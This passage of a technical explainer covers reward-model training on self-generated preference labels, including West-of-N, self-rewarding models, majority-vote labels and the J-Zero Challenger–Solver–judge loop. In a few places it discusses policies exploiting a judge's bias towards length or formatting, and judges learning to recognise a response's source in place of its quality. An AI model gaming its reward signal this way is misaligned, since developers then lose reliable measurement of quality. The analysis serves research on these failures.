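Most recipes mark the higher-scoring response as chosen. The margin of chosen over rejected is then positive, and every training step on the pair widens it. If the judge scores a bad poem one point above a good one, its own label increases the error with a gradient of magnitude 0.27, whereas a correct label would reduce the error with a gradient of magnitude 0.73. As with other noise-free labels, no finite margin minimizes the loss.

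Training on self-labels can therefore correct the judge's ranking of a pair only through what the judge learns from other pairs, which carries over because the judge scores all pairs with the same parameters. Suppose a judge's score is 0.5 times a response's accuracy plus 0.6 times its length. In most pairs, one response is one unit more accurate and both are equally long, so the judge labels them correctly. In a few pairs, the more accurate response is also one unit shorter, so the judge scores it 0.1 lower and labels the pair wrongly.

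With ten ordinary pairs for each conflicting one, small steps raise the weight on accuracy faster than the weight on length. The weight on accuracy overtakes the weight on length at about 0.62, and the judge starts to label the conflicting pairs correctly. With only two ordinary pairs for each conflicting one, the weight on length stays larger and the error becomes permanent. The same mechanism can cause errors on pairs that the judge used to rank correctly.

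Any other improvement needs information from outside the judge's current ranking. Developers can keep only the pairs whose labels are more likely to be right, take labels from a different model, mix in older human labels, or sample new kinds of response. Most methods combine several of these, so it is hard to tell which one produced the gain.

### The best and worst of 64 responses

In 2024 Pace and colleagues combined all of them in West-of-N. The policy generates 64 responses to a prompt, and a teacher model picks the best as the chosen response and the worst as the rejected one.

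The teacher is a pairwise judge, which reads two responses together and picks the better one. Comparing every pair would take 2,016 comparisons, so the researchers ran an elimination tournament instead. The first round compares 32 random pairs. Winners then face winners and losers face losers until one response remains in each group, for a total of 94 comparisons.

Reinforcement learning needs a score for each response, so the researchers then trained a student judge that reads one response at a time. Half of its training pairs came from West-of-N and half from people. The paper introduces the student through the Bradley–Terry model, but in practice the researchers trained it to classify a response as "good" or "bad", much like the classifier Sun and colleagues proposed.

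The most detailed results are for summaries of Reddit posts, with a policy and judges of 11 billion parameters. The researchers trained the teacher on half of the human-labelled pairs and took only the prompts from the other half. In the table, accuracy is how often the judge agreed with held-out human labels. The win rate is how often the judge's pick from 64 responses beat a single response from the policy, according to a separate model trained on held-out human labels.

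| Training data for the judge | Accuracy | Best-of-64 win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the human pairs | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| The same, plus self-labelled random pairs | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| The same, plus best against random response | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| The same, plus West-of-N pairs | 72.5% | 90.4% |

Plain self-training made the judge slightly worse, while West-of-N improved both measures. In Yang and colleagues' model, a noisy reader labels 75% of random pairs correctly, but about 99.9% when it pairs the responses it scores highest and lowest out of 64. In the actual experiment, Pace and colleagues checked the labels with GPT-4 and found that accuracy rose with the number of samples, eventually exceeding that of human pairs labelled with high confidence.

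New information also came from sources other than selection. The pairwise teacher was 72.5% accurate, the same as the finished student, so part of the gain may be knowledge passed on from a better model. A pairwise teacher also produced larger gains than a scalar one. The West-of-N responses came from the policy itself, whereas the human pairs contained responses that the policy was very unlikely to write. This may explain why West-of-N raised accuracy by up to about 2.3 points across the experiments, compared with about one point for doubling the human data.

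Keeping only the pairs on which the teacher was most confident improved the results further. Earlier research had found that the same kind of filtering made judges worse when the labels came from people. Pace and colleagues suggest that human labels on close pairs are still useful because people are a better guide to true preferences than the teacher is. The judge's own label on a pair it scores almost equally is close to random, so it adds little information.

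The researchers also repeated the procedure, using each new judge as the next teacher and sampling fresh responses after reinforcement learning. Accuracy on the human pairs fell, but the judge's best-of-N picks kept improving. They argue that accuracy on the human pairs mattered less because those pairs no longer resembled what the policy wrote. That is plausible, but agreement with people would also fall if the judge and the model used to evaluate its picks had the same blind spots. New human labels on the later policy's responses would distinguish the two explanations.

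### A guarantee that excludes the worst errors

Pace and colleagues proved a lower bound on the accuracy of West-of-N labels. Suppose the teacher's estimate of the probability that one response beats another is never off by more than ε. Then, as the number of samples grows, the true probability that the best-scoring response beats the worst-scoring one is at least 1 − 2ε.

The proof has three steps:

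1. For the selected pair, the true probability is at most ε below the teacher's.
2. The teacher's probability for this pair is at least as high as for any other pair, because the method selects the highest.
3. For every other pair, the teacher's probability is at most ε below the true one.

The selected pair's true probability is therefore within 2ε of the highest true probability among all the pairs the policy could write. The proof assumes this highest value is 1, so the policy must be able to write two responses so different that everyone prefers the same one. If at most 80% of readers agree on the better response in any pair, the guaranteed probability drops from 1 − 2ε to 0.8 − 2ε.

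The limit on the teacher's error is a bigger problem, because it has to hold for every pair. An average accuracy of 72.5% does not establish that, and West-of-N selects the pairs on which the teacher's output is most extreme. Suppose 2% of the policy's responses contain a phrase that the teacher always scores highest, although readers would rank such responses last. About 4% of random pairs contain one response with the phrase and get a wrong label. But 73% of pools of 64 contain at least one such response, and in each of those pools one becomes the chosen response. For these pairs ε is close to 1, so the guarantee is useless.

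The researchers recognise this danger and found no sign of it with up to 64 samples. Their teachers apparently made few errors of this kind on those policies' responses. A policy trained for a long time on a judge's scores may write many more responses that cause such errors.

### Confidence filtering in stages

Huang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs*, relied mainly on filtering. They trained a judge on 15% of a labelled dataset, hid the other labels, and had the judge relabel those pairs over several rounds. The responses came from the dataset rather than from the model, so new responses cannot explain the gains.

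The judge gives each response a score between 0 and 1, read as the probability that the response is good. In the first stage, the researchers keep a pair only if one response scores above 0.55 and the other below 0.45. When too few pairs qualify, the second stage accepts pairs whose scores differ by more than 0.3, even if the judge rates both responses as good or both as bad. Training ends when neither filter finds enough pairs.

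They replaced the Bradley–Terry loss with a hinge loss, max(0, Δ − m), where m is the judge's score for the preferred response minus its score for the rejected one, and Δ is the desired margin. The gradient is zero once m reaches Δ, so training on a wrong self-label cannot widen the margin indefinitely. The table gives the accuracy of judges built on Llama 3 8B.

| Dataset | 15% of the labels | After self-labelling | All the labels |
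|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 56.9% | 68.6% | 70.5% |
| Summaries | 58.0% | 68.4% | 68.6% |
| UltraFeedback | 62.5% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| StackOverflow | 69.0% | 70.8% | 69.0% |

Across all models and datasets, accuracy rose by 7.9 points on average. On HH-RLHF, a judge trained on 60% of the human labels and then on its own labels reached 71.8%, higher than a judge trained on all the human labels. Some of the gain may come from longer training, because every round reuses the data from earlier rounds, and the 15% judge did not get these extra passes. That would help explain how a judge that started barely better than chance reached nearly 70% by training on its own labels.

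The first round brought the largest gain, 4.5 points on average, and the second brought the smallest. Huang and colleagues conclude that more pairs of the same easy kind add little, so they change the filter for the third round.

They also argue that accuracy can never fall from one round to the next, but their assumptions are too weak to guarantee this. They assume that the first judge is right more than half the time and that its confident predictions are too. If a judge is 70% accurate overall but its confident labels are only 60% accurate, training on those labels can easily make it worse. In their experiments, the second round did lower the accuracy of the Llama 2 13B judge on UltraFeedback.

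A fixed confidence threshold also becomes less strict over time, because self-training widens the margins even if the ranking is no more accurate. A pair with a margin of 1 fails a 90% threshold but passes once all the scores triple. Developers could instead keep a fixed share of the pairs, as Pace and colleagues did, or recalibrate the probabilities on human labels after each round.

### Soft labels and self-rewarding models

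A label from another model can be informative even without filtering. The derivative of the loss is σ(m) − t, so a soft label changes the judge wherever the two models' probabilities differ.

Constitutional AI used soft labels of this kind in 2022. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues used the probabilities that the labelling model gave to the two responses as training targets for the judge, which they called a preference model. They used these labels for harmlessness and human labels for helpfulness.

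Soft labels worked better than hard ones. When the labelling model reasoned in writing before it answered, its probabilities were usually close to 0% or 100%, and the researchers got better results by limiting them to between 40% and 60%. For a target of 60%, the loss is lowest when the two scores differ by about 0.41, so this limit kept the judge's scores close together.

AI labels can also replace the human labels in West-of-N. Pace and colleagues had the language model PaLM 2 label the initial pairs, then added West-of-N pairs. The result was about as good as when humans labelled the initial pairs.

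In 2024, Yuan, Pang and colleagues used one model as both policy and judge in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model wrote several responses to each prompt and scored them on a five-point scale described in its instructions. The researchers paired the highest- and lowest-scoring responses, trained the model on the pairs with DPO, and used the new version for both roles in the next round. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 9.9% to 20.4% between the first and third versions.

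In this loop, the model judges by following written instructions, with no separate judge trained with the Bradley–Terry loss. It can therefore apply knowledge about good answers that it doesn't reliably use when it writes. This limited knowledge is the source of new information. The earlier experiments with Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models showed that the chosen and rejected responses in such a loop become more alike from round to round.

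### Labels from agreement

Many recent methods, including Lin and colleagues' method for numerical questions, use a model's most common answer as the label. In mathematics, this approach is called test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL). The policy writes dozens of solutions, and training rewards those whose final answer matches the most common one.

For a judge that gives verdicts in words, a majority vote mostly removes random variation. If the judge picks the first response in 60% of its attempts, a large enough vote will almost always pick it. The vote turns the judge's current ranking into a hard label, and training on that label alone can only reinforce the ranking.

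In *ConsistRM*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) also used the judge's earlier labels. Their judge gives eight verdicts on each pair, each scored −1 if it favours the first response and +1 if it favours the second. The average verdict is added to the average of all earlier labels for the same pair, and the sign of the sum is the new label. If five of eight verdicts favour the first response, the current average is −0.25. If the three earlier labels all favoured the second, their average is +1, so the sum is +0.75 and the second response remains the chosen one. When the sum is zero, the pair gives no reward.

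The judge trains by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for verdicts that match the label and −1 for those that don't. Matching verdicts get another 0.1 if their written reasoning is among the most similar to the rest.

For a judge built on Qwen3 8B, the average score on five benchmarks rose from 70.9% to 73.5%. Plain majority voting reached 71.7%, and reinforcement learning with human labels reached 72.5%. Without the history, the judge averaged 70.4%, slightly below the untrained model. Label accuracy rose from 80.3% to 91.5% over 320 training steps.

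Liang and colleagues describe the method as free of human labels, but they used human labels to filter the training pairs. They removed every pair on which the original model agreed with the human label in all eight attempts, which left only pairs the judge got wrong at least once. The judge could not have selected these pairs without the human labels. The result is still unusual because it covers preference pairs, whereas most measurements of self-made labels come from mathematics.

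In *CoVerRL*, Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 1.7B on maths problems with majority voting, which uses no outside information. About 70% of the majority answers were right, and this share did not improve. Reward accuracy, the share of solutions given the correct reward, fell from about 95% to 80%.

Reward accuracy can start higher than label accuracy because, even when the majority answer is wrong, a solution with a different wrong answer correctly gets no reward. If 64 solutions give 30 different wrong answers, most of the solutions correctly get no reward. As training makes the solutions more uniform, more of them share the wrong majority answer and are rewarded.

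In CoVerRL, the same model writes and checks the solutions. For each problem, it writes 32 solutions, then reads up to eight that give the majority answer and judges whether each is correct. The researchers use the problem for training only if more than half of these verdicts are positive. To train the model to check solutions, they treat those with the majority answer as correct and those with the rarest answer as incorrect, using equal numbers of each. In a related set-up without this balance, the model learned to reject every solution.

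Label accuracy then rose from 75% to 88%, and reward accuracy stayed above 90%. The check caught nearly 50% of wrong solutions, up from about 22%, while rejecting only about 5% of correct ones. The model also got better at judging other models' responses. Llama 3.2 3B, trained the same way, improved from 58.6 to 70.0 on RewardBench.

Checking helps because reading a solution can reveal errors that don't show up when counting answers. Pan and colleagues also tried discarding problems with small majorities. This improved the labels at first, but the advantage disappeared as the model's answers became more uniform, a weakness of any fixed confidence threshold.

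When a program can test part of the answer, the evidence can come from outside the model. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) had a language model turn each solution into a short Python program and run it. A solution whose answer matches the program's output gets extra votes. For example, if six solutions agree on a wrong answer and four on the right one, the right answer wins 12 to 6 when two of its four solutions are confirmed and count for five votes each.

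For a small maths model, this raised accuracy from 15.8% to 20.8% on AIME 2024, a set of difficult competition problems. On the easier MATH-500, the gain was only 1.6 points, less than the variation between runs. Liao and colleagues found that the majority answer was wrong much more often on hard problems, so there were more errors for outside evidence to correct. Poems can't be tested this way, and they have no final answers to count for a majority vote.

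### Why self-rewarding can work

Training on a model's own preferences can improve its output without improving its knowledge. In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed a simplified version of this training. The reward for a response is the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to it, so the model gets higher rewards for responses it was already more likely to write.

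The best policy under a penalty of strength β again multiplies each response's probability by e^(J/β). Here the score J is the logarithm of that probability, so each round raises the probabilities to the power 1 + 1/β and rescales them. With β = 1, each round squares them before rescaling. If a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, the first answer's share then grows to 69%, 84% and 96% over three rounds, whether or not that answer is right.

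The average can still improve. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 60% on seven questions out of ten and 40% on the other three, and a single wrong answer has the remaining probability. The model is right 54% of the time at first and 68% after three rounds, and its accuracy approaches 70%. The most common answer is right on 70% of questions throughout, so the model becomes more consistent but doesn't solve any question on which that answer was wrong. The flat label accuracy that Pan and colleagues observed under majority voting fits this pattern.

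Fu and colleagues show when a single round of training is unreliable. They define a number κ₀, the average over prompts of 1/p, where p is the starting model's probability for its most likely response. A model that always gives its favourite response a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a κ₀ of 1,000. They count a prompt as a failure if, after training, the model's most likely response still has a probability of one half or less. In the worst case, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the failure rate after one round on n samples is at least

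√(κ₀ · log|Π| / n),

where |Π| is the number of models that training could choose from. A single round therefore fails when the model starts out undecided and has too few samples.

Long responses make this much harder. If the most likely token has a probability of at most 90% at each step, the most likely response of 100 tokens has a probability of at most 0.9^100, and κ₀ is at least about 38,000. For open-ended writing, the goal is also questionable, because a model that gives half its probability to one poem has lost most of its variety.

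The paper's second main result is that repeated rounds overcome a poor start. After T rounds, the bound on the share of prompts whose top response has a probability of at most 1 − δ is proportional to

(1 / (γδ√n)) · (1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)).

Here c is the lowest probability that any version of the model gives to its top response on any prompt, and γ is the smallest gap between the log-probabilities of the top two responses. The second term in the brackets, which depends on the starting model, shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds.

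However, the definition of c includes the starting model, so no prompt can have a 1/p above 1/c. This means κ₀ is at most 1/c and √κ₀ is at most 1/√c. The term that shrinks is therefore never larger than the term that stays, and any number of extra rounds can at most halve the bound. The formula for the number of rounds needed, log(cκ₀)/log(1 + √(nc)), always gives zero or less. A guarantee of recovery from a poor start would need a different definition of c. The lower bound for one round does not depend on c, so it is unaffected.

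Both results also concern only how confident the model is in its favourite response, so a model that is 99% sure of a wrong answer counts as a success. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds do not fit any outside preference, and their theory gives no reason to expect that later rounds will.

### Falling label accuracy before a collapse

Label accuracy can fall in practice, although it stays constant in the simplified theory, where each prompt's favourite answer never changes. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen3 models on maths problems with three kinds of label: the true answers, the majority answers, and only the majority answers that were correct.

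With majority answers, performance improved at first and then dropped sharply. Label accuracy had been declining steadily before the drop. Training stayed stable when the researchers removed the wrong labels, which is good evidence that those labels caused the drop. Removing them required the answer key, so the method can help diagnose the problem but not fix it.

The decline most likely happens because the model uses the same parameters for every question. Training on a wrong label for one question can change the model's answer to another that it used to get right, as in the example with accuracy and length. The next round then starts with more wrong labels. Fu and colleagues' theory excludes much of this by assuming that the model can always represent the best policy under the penalty.

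Liang and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this, since their labels became more accurate during training. Removing the wrong labels changed the average benchmark score only from 73.5% to 73.3%. But late in training only about 9.5% of their labels were wrong, and the labels partly depended on earlier versions of the judge. A small share of errors can be harmless if most of the other pairs improve the judge.

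Wang and colleagues also tested how much a few true answers help. The table shows the 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on six maths benchmarks.

| Labels | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 14.7% |
| Majority answers only | 32.0% |
| True answers for a random 20%, majority answers for the rest | 32.2% |
| True answers where they change training most, majority answers for the rest | 35.0% |
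| CARE: true answers for a predicted 20%, doubtful majority answers dropped | 37.1% |
| True answers only | 41.1% |

Random true answers added almost nothing while the wrong majority answers remained in the data. The method in the fourth row uses the answer key to choose questions, measuring how much the true answer would change the rewards. CARE has to predict this change, using small classifiers based on the model's hidden states, the lengths of its solutions and how much its answers vary. It still does better than the method in the fourth row, probably because it also discards majority answers that are likely to be wrong.

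These experiments used maths problems with one correct answer, so researchers could measure label accuracy at every step. A developer who trains a judge on open-ended responses has no answer key, and the judge's agreement with its own labels stays high even as the labels get worse. Only fresh labels from outside the loop would reveal the decline. The results for CARE suggest using most additional outside labels on pairs where the judge is probably wrong, and leaving out doubtful pairs that nobody has checked.

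## A full example: how J-Zero trains its judge

J-Zero (Chu et al., August 2026) labels its preference pairs by construction. It uses them to keep training the judge with the Bradley–Terry loss, alongside the policy.

### One iteration

The loop has three models: a Challenger that writes tasks, a Solver that answers them, and a judge that scores the answers. The Challenger and the Solver start as copies of one base model, Qwen3 4B or Qwen3 8B in the main experiments. A base model has been trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. The judge starts from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, an existing reward model from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025).

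Each iteration has three stages:

1. The Challenger trains for 5 steps. Its prompt asks for one challenging request that a real user might make, such as an email, a travel plan or a small program, with maths in no more than about one request in six. The Challenger earns more reward for tasks that the Solver struggles to answer.
2. The Solver trains for 15 steps, with the judge's scores as its reward. Each step uses 128 tasks and five answers to each, so the Solver writes 9,600 answers per iteration.
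3. The judge trains for 8 steps on 64 pairs each, or 512 pairs in total. Its learning rate is 5 × 10⁻⁷, half that of the other two models.

The next iteration starts from the three updated models.

Chu and colleagues want stage 3 to correct the judge's mistakes in ranking the newest responses, where differences in quality are hardest to assess. They do not take labels from the judge's own scores because those would only repeat the same mistakes.

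### The two types of pair

Half of the judge's pairs are role pairs, in which the Challenger and the Solver answer the same task and the Solver's answer is treated as the chosen one. The two models began as identical copies, but the Solver has since trained on answering tasks and the Challenger only on writing them.

The other half are decomposition pairs, in which the Solver's ordinary answer is the rejected one. For the chosen answer, the Challenger splits the task into three to five simpler subtasks, the Solver answers each separately, and the Challenger combines the results into one response. In one example, the task is to plan a week in Paris for a family with two children. The Challenger's subtasks are to find transport from New York, choose hotels, plan daily activities, suggest restaurants, and arrange everything into a day-by-day schedule.

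Role pairs mostly teach the judge to recognise answers worse than the Solver's. But the Solver can only improve if the judge also gives higher scores to answers that are better than the Solver's usual ones. Decomposition is meant to supply such answers by giving the Solver easier questions and more computation for each task.

Splitting a task into subtasks suits a travel plan better than a piece of fiction. For a character sketch of an eighteenth-century aristocrat, the Challenger's subtasks included the character's appearance, his backstory, and the sketch's tone and style. A writer can't easily produce the tone separately from the text, and a sketch assembled from separate parts may be less coherent than one written in a single attempt.

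### How often the labels were right

To check the labels, Chu and colleagues gave every training pair from the run with the 4-billion-parameter policy to Claude Opus 4.8, which was not part of the training loop. Claude compared the two responses in each pair in both orders, and the researchers dropped ties.

Opus initially agreed with 87.9% of the labels on role pairs, but agreement later fell to about 66%. The researchers attribute the decline to harder tasks, on which both models do badly and their answers differ less in quality. Agreement on the decomposition pairs rose instead. At iteration 1, Opus preferred the recombined answer in only 21.1% of pairs, so most of those labels were wrong. The share first passed half at the fourth iteration and later reached roughly 70% to 80%. Decomposition apparently helps only when the Solver can answer the subtasks reliably.

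These figures probably overstate how far the labels were from random. Opus had to name a winner every time, so a tie presumably means its choice changed with the order of the responses. The responses in such pairs are likely to be close in quality, with labels that are right about half the time. The audit also cut off very long responses, which could affect the results for recombined answers if they tend to be longer.

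Some early role pairs may have been easy for another reason. Base models often repeat themselves or copy the prompt instead of answering it, and the instructions to Opus penalised both faults heavily. If the Challenger made these mistakes more often than the Solver, many labels would be correct but teach the judge little about good writing.

### What the judge can learn from the mix

At iteration 1, 87.9% of role labels and 21.1% of decomposition labels were correct, so an equal mix of the two types had a label accuracy of 54.5%. For a judge that uses only true quality, the best margin at this accuracy is ln(0.545/0.455) ≈ 0.18. With decomposition pairs alone, the best margin would be −1.32, so the judge would learn to prefer the worse response. Late in training, 66% of role labels and about 75% of decomposition labels were correct, which raises the best margin for the mix to about 0.87.

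The Skywork judge already separates many good and bad answers by more than 0.18. If the better response scores 2 points higher, the judge gives it an 88% probability of being preferred, but only 54.5% of the labels match. The average push on the margin is 0.545 − 0.881 ≈ −0.34, which narrows it. The first few updates would therefore tend to weaken the judge's existing preferences for quality. Each iteration has only eight steps, at a low learning rate, which limits the damage.

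The judge could fit the labels much more closely by recognising where each response came from than by judging its quality. This shortcut affects all pairs labelled by construction. At the best margin of 0.18, a judge that uses only quality has an average loss of 0.689, barely below the 0.693 from giving every response the same score. A judge that always scores recombined answers above the Solver's direct answers, and those above the Challenger's, agrees with every label. With a margin of 3 on every pair, its loss would be 0.049.

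The Solver's direct answers make this shortcut harder to learn, because they are chosen in role pairs and rejected in decomposition pairs. Suppose the judge adds b points to any response that it recognises as a direct answer from the Solver, and otherwise gives all responses equal scores. The margin is b on role pairs and −b on decomposition pairs, so the average loss is

½·log(1 + e^(−b)) + ½·log(1 + e^b).

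The loss is lowest, at 0.693, when b = 0 and recognising the Solver has no effect on the scores. At b = 1, it rises to 0.813. Recognising the Challenger's writing style does not help either, because the Challenger writes the rejected answer in role pairs and the final text of the chosen answer in decomposition pairs.

A judge could still use other cues. It could learn one feature that marks the Challenger's direct answers and another that marks recombined answers, then lower its scores for the first and raise them for the second. For example, if recombined answers tend to have a separate section for each subtask, the judge might reward sections in general, and the Solver would then learn to write them whether or not they improved its answers.

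A direct test would be to take the decomposition pairs in which Opus preferred the Solver's direct answer and see which response the trained judge scores higher. If the judge usually scores the recombined answer higher, it has probably learned to recognise the source.

### Two loops that train no judge

Chu and colleagues compared J-Zero with two earlier methods that also generate their own tasks. In *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a Challenger and a Solver on maths, using the Solver's most common answer as the label. The Solver answers each question ten times. If p is the share of answers that match the most common one, the Challenger earns 1 − 2|p − ½|, minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the batch. Before the penalty, the Challenger earns 1 for a question if five of the ten answers agree and 0.2 if nine do. The Solver then trains on questions for which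 three to seven answers agree.

As the questions became harder, the most common answer was wrong more often. Huang, Yu and colleagues compared it with GPT-4o's answers, which they treated as correct, and found that its accuracy as a label fell from 79% to 69% and then to 63% over three iterations. The 4-billion-parameter model's average maths score peaked at 49.1 after the third iteration and dropped to 46.5 after the fourth. The 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked after the first. R-Zero, like other methods based on majority answers, is also unsuited to open-ended tasks.

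*G-Zero* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of loop to open-ended tasks. A Proposer writes a request and a hint, and a Generator answers the request once with the hint and once without it. The answer written with the hint becomes the chosen response, and the Generator trains directly on the pairs with DPO. As in J-Zero, the labels come from how the pairs are constructed, but G-Zero has no judge.

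The Proposer's reward depends on how much the hint changes the Generator's predictions. Let a₁, …, a_T be the tokens of the answer written without the hint, q the request and h the hint. The measure, called Hint-δ, is

δ = (1/T) · Σ [log π(a_t | q, a_<t) − log π(a_t | q, h, a_<t)],

where the sum runs over all T tokens, a_<t stands for the tokens before a_t, and π is the probability that the Generator gives to the next token. The value is large if the hint makes the original answer much less likely. In the first round with Qwen3 8B, the pairs kept for training had average values between 0.04 and 0.06, depending on the kind of task. A value of 0.05 means that the hint lowered the probability of a typical token by about 5%.

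A misleading hint can change the predictions as much as a useful one, so Hint-δ does not show whether the answer improved. Huang, Liu and colleagues proved a performance guarantee for a simplified version of the method, but the guarantee weakens as more of the hinted answers are worse. For DPO, they keep only the half of the pairs with the lowest Hint-δ values, partly because a very informative hint may give away the solution.

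They didn't use a judge because its ability may limit how far the policy can improve, and because the policy may learn to exploit the judge's preferences for length or formatting. They also argue that a reward model trained on the same pairs would only add approximation errors. But DPO learns from the answers in its pairs, whereas a judge can also score new ones. In J-Zero, a judge that trains on only 512 pairs scores 9,600 answers per iteration for the Solver.

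The G-Zero paper reports modest gains in its own tests. After two rounds, the average of seven measures rose from 33.95 to 35.43 for Qwen3 8B and from 42.77 to 43.90 for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Qwen's AlpacaEval 2.0 score fell slightly, from 8.94 to 8.47, while Llama's rose from 24.12 to 27.86.

### How much the updated judge contributed

The table shows Chu and colleagues' results with Qwen3 4B. The verifiable score combines 11 benchmarks in maths, general reasoning and following precise instructions. The open-ended score is the average of AlpacaEval 2.0, Arena-Hard 2.0 and EQ-Bench Creative Writing.

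| Method | Verifiable | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44.91 | 9.58 |
| G-Zero | 47.41 | 10.89 |
| R-Zero | 49.64 | 12.66 |
| J-Zero with a frozen judge | 52.72 | 16.37 |
| J-Zero without decomposition pairs | 53.20 | 18.71 |
| J-Zero without role pairs | 53.68 | 19.55 |
| J-Zero | 54.38 | 20.81 |

Freezing the judge lowered the verifiable score by 1.66 points and the open-ended score by 4.44. Removing either type of pair lowered the scores less, so each type is useful on its own. With Qwen3 8B, the full method scored 58.55 on verifiable tasks and 23.41 on open-ended ones, compared with 54.99 and 15.54 for R-Zero.

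Much of J-Zero's advantage comes from starting with a good judge. Even with that judge frozen, J-Zero beat R-Zero by 3.08 points on verifiable tasks and 3.71 on open-ended ones. Comparing J-Zero with G-Zero doesn't isolate the effect of having a judge, because G-Zero also trains with DPO and updates only a small set of added parameters. When Chu and colleagues updated all of G-Zero's parameters, its performance fell. Comparing J-Zero with its frozen-judge run is a better test of whether updating the judge helps, because only that part of the method changes.

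Decomposition pairs were the more useful type, which is surprising because most of their labels were wrong for the first three iterations. Those iterations included only 24 judge updates, which may have been too few to do lasting harm. The labels may also have become accurate sooner in the run without role pairs, but the audit covers only the full method.

J-Zero kept improving on both groups of benchmarks through all ten iterations, whereas R-Zero and G-Zero peaked at the second. The researchers stopped each run when the average score on either group began to fall and reported the checkpoint before the decline, which can slightly inflate any method's results. J-Zero was still improving when the training budget ran out, so it may have been able to improve further with more iterations.

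The frozen-judge run stayed close to the full method for three iterations and then levelled off. Chu and colleagues believe the Solver had reached the limit of what the frozen judge could assess, so the judge's scores no longer separated good answers from bad ones. The timing also fits the label audit, in which most decomposition labels became correct at about the point when updating the judge started to help. Before then, the judge had little reliable information to learn from.

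The gains on open-ended tasks are uneven. AlpacaEval rose from 6.22 to 28.56, which accounts for about two thirds of the 11.23-point increase in the average. EQ-Bench rose from 20.83 to 30.36. On Arena-Hard, which compared the Solver with much stronger models, it still won only 4.8% of comparisons on hard prompts and 2.2% on creative writing.

### A judge less swayed by style

The judge's accuracy also rose on RM-Bench, which was not part of the loop, from 92.61% to 93.95% over ten iterations. Chat improved the most, by 3.70 points, followed by maths with 1.24, code with 0.34 and safety with 0.10.

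The results by difficulty help explain what changed. RM-Bench has three versions of each response, which differ in length and Markdown formatting (*Patterning in Practice*, 2026). In easy pairs the correct response has the more elaborate style, in normal pairs the styles match, and in hard pairs the incorrect response is more elaborate. A judge that favours long or formatted answers therefore does well on easy pairs and badly on hard ones.

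| RM-Bench pairs | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 97.40% | 96.66% | −0.74 |
| Normal | – | – | +0.01 |
| Hard | 85.08% | 89.85% | +4.77 |

Chu and colleagues conclude that the judge became a stronger reward model. More precisely, it became less biased towards elaborate answers. Its accuracy rose on hard pairs, fell slightly on easy ones and hardly changed on normal ones, as we would expect if it gave style less weight. Style gives no clue on normal pairs, so without a clear improvement there, there is little sign that the judge got better at recognising correct content.

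This reduced bias still helps in training, because a policy can exploit a judge's preference for polish. It is also evidence against one form of the source shortcut. If the chosen responses had usually been longer or more heavily formatted, and the judge had learned that cue, its accuracy on hard pairs should have fallen. The test does not cover other cues, such as phrases that recombined answers tend to share.

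More curated data can produce a larger improvement. Liu and colleagues trained another version of the same judge with extra pairs whose labels their procedure had found to be wrong and then reversed. Its accuracy on hard pairs was 93.5%, compared with 86.5% for the version J-Zero starts from. They measured the starting version's accuracy as 1.4 points higher than J-Zero's test did, so small differences between the two evaluations are not meaningful.

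### A smaller judge and a different policy

Chu and colleagues repeated the Qwen3 4B experiment with a 3-billion-parameter Skywork judge.

| Judge | Verifiable, frozen | Verifiable, updated | Open-ended, frozen | Open-ended, updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 52.72 | 54.38 | 16.37 | 20.81 |
| 3 billion parameters | 52.06 | 52.62 | 19.58 | 22.33 |

Updating the judge helped at both sizes and on both kinds of task, so the main result is less likely to be luck. But the smaller judge led to better results on open-ended tasks than the larger one, whether frozen or updated. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the frozen 8-billion-parameter judge limited the Solver because it had reached the limit of its own ability. Liu and colleagues measured the smaller judge's accuracy on RM-Bench at 81.1%, against 92.8% for the larger one, so the smaller judge's limit should be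 lower.

The Solver may instead have found weaknesses specific to the larger judge, and updating the judge may have partly repaired them. Open-ended scores may also vary by several points from run to run. If so, the smaller frozen judge's 3.21-point advantage could be due to chance, and the 4.44-point benefit of updating the larger judge would be less certain too.

The gains were much smaller with Llama 3.2 3B Instruct as the policy. J-Zero raised the model's verifiable score from 44.13 to 46.02 and its open-ended score from 16.97 to 17.32. R-Zero reached 44.91 and 17.05, while G-Zero ended slightly below the starting model on both. Unlike the Qwen base models, this Llama model had already been trained as an assistant. Some of the large open-ended gains with Qwen may therefore come from learning basic assistant behaviour, such as answering the request and stopping at the right place. The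 experiment can't confirm this, because the two policies also differ in size and family.

Chu and colleagues tested policies with up to 8 billion parameters. They did not test models trained to produce long chains of reasoning, and they leave generative judges to future work.

### Human labels behind a "zero data" method

The "zero data" in J-Zero's full name is true only of the training loop, which uses no outside tasks or preference labels. The judge had already learned from a great deal of human judgement before the loop began. Liu and colleagues collected 40 million preference pairs from public datasets and trained the judge on a curated set of 26 million with the Bradley–Terry loss. Human annotators checked some of the pairs, using search engines for factual claims and having code run to test it. Language models then labelled many more, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples.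 J-Zero's ten iterations add 5,120 pairs, about 0.02% of the 26 million.

In a test of one round of curation, human curation raised the judge's average benchmark score by 2.3 points, while filtering by language models alone raised it by 0.1. J-Zero's experiments therefore show that self-generated pairs can help maintain a good judge as the policy changes, but not that a loop can build one from a base model without human preferences.

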